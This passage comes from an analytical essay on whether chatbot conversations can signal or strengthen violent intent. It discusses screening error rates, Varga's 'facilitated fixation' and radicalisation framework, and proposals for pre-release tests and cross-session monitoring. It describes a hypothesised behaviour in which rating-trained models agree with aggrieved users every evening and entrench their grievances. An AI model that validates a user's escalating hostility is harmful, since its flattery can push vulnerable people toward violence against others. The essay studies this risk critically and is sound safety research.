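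Threat assessors could reasonably work with a group in which 8% are planning violence. But the improvement depends on the reviewers not making the same mistakes as the screen. If both use only the conversation, both could misclassify convincing dark humour as a real threat. Assessors who talk to relatives or check police records have new information, so they are more likely to catch the screen's errors.

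The practitioners' reply therefore leaves the company to decide whom to refer. Coding a case with the TRAP-18 took the trained humans at least two and a half hours. At that rate, coding all 1.2 million flagged users would take at least three million hours, or about 1,500 people working for a year. ChatGPT could do it faster, but with the same error rate it would produce just as many false alarms. Some people planning violence will also never mention it to the chatbot, and none of these numbers include them.

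### Whether a chatbot can strengthen a motive

Several threat assessors think that conversations with a chatbot can change an attacker's motive, which misuse evaluators usually take as given. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones about "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and get it, along with help planning. Another assessor, who had seen about half a dozen such cases, said that technical answers made insecure people feel powerful. If they are right, a model's help can affect motive as well as capability, even when the information is freely available elsewhere.

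Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that a chatbot, which analysts usually treat as a tool for someone who already has a harmful aim, can also shape that aim. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with users. If someone complains about an enemy, his friends may tell him he is exaggerating, but a chatbot may agree with him every evening. He can become attached to it, and his views can gradually grow more extreme. Because the chatbot repeats his own reasoning, he may also feel that he reached his conclusions alone, which would make it harder to talk him out of them.

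The idea is credible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Varga says the five mechanisms in his framework are partly his own extensions of earlier research, and he developed a product that monitors conversations for signs of radicalisation. He concedes that in several of his recent cases, including a stabbing at a Finnish school, the attacker used the chatbot mainly as a source of information. His clearest example of a chatbot as an environment, Tumbler Ridge, is based on allegations in lawsuits. A leading practitioner told Mother Jones that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence, since attackers' motives usually have many influences.

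Collecting such cases after attacks can't show an effect either. If 60% of teenagers talk to chatbots, about 60% of teenage attackers will have done so even if chatbots have no influence on anyone. Some of them will also have told the chatbot about their anger, because people who are already fixated on something talk about it constantly. To tell whether chatbots have an effect, researchers would have to compare similar angry people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used more and less agreeable ones. Varga himself says the field needs research that follows people forward in time. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating the potential of ChatGPT's responses "to influence behaviour", but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

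A chatbot could also weaken a motive. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to calm distressed users and direct them to local help. Suppose 10,000 users are angry enough with somebody to consider violence, and 20 of them would attack within a year if they had no chatbot. A flattering model persuades one in a thousand of the others to attack, so there are about 30 attacks. A model that argues with its users persuades nobody to attack and talks a quarter of the 20 out of it, so there are 15. There are twice as many attacks with the flattering model, even though the two models could get the same score on every test of technical help.

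If effects of this kind are real, the share of users who would attack depends partly on the model, so evaluators can't treat it as fixed. A model too weak to help anyone plan an attack could still lead to more attempts, and the ceiling argument doesn't rule this out. This probably matters most for attacks that take little skill, where people already have the means and a change of mind may be enough. A change of mind alone would make much less difference to someone who wanted to start an epidemic but didn't know how.

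### Before release and after it

Threat assessors could help developers write better tests. Most test questions have no conversation history, but an assessor could draw on old cases to write several weeks of conversation in which a user's complaints narrow to one person and he begins to sound desperate. Evaluators could check whether the model agrees with him, challenges him or suggests that he talk to somebody, and when the automated system flags him. They should also include conversations with hunters, war historians and people who are only venting, in realistic numbers, to see how many false alarms the system produces.

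They could also give the same conversations to the company's reviewers. If two reviewers often disagree about whether to call the police, as the trained coders did about some of the longer-term characteristics, the company needs clearer criteria before it has a real case. Researchers could measure a model's effect on motive more directly by having volunteers with an ordinary grievance talk to different versions of the model and comparing how angry they are afterwards. The trial would estimate only the first step towards an attack, because very few angry people become violent and researchers couldn't ethically wait to see who does.

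Several warning behaviours can't be identified in a test with invented users or in a single conversation. An energy burst, for example, is an increase over what is normal for that person, so recognising one requires knowing what was normal. Varga therefore wants companies to look for patterns across sessions, such as growing fixation or the rehearsal of an attack, on services that already store and scan conversations for safety. This would intrude considerably on conversations that users think of as private, and he also wants defined thresholds and decisions that others can audit. Such monitoring would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Mother Jones reports that companies rarely look at the accounts they sell to other businesses, although most of the chatbot cases one assessor had seen involved a risk of violence at work.

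Monitoring could eventually supply the forward-looking data that Almond and colleagues want. A company would record the warning signs in each flagged account, and the police would later report which users had become violent. The results would be hard to interpret because a referral is meant to prevent violence. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have been dangerous. Comparing accounts just above the referral threshold with those just below it would help distinguish these possibilities, but attacks are so rare that even a very large company might need many years of cases.
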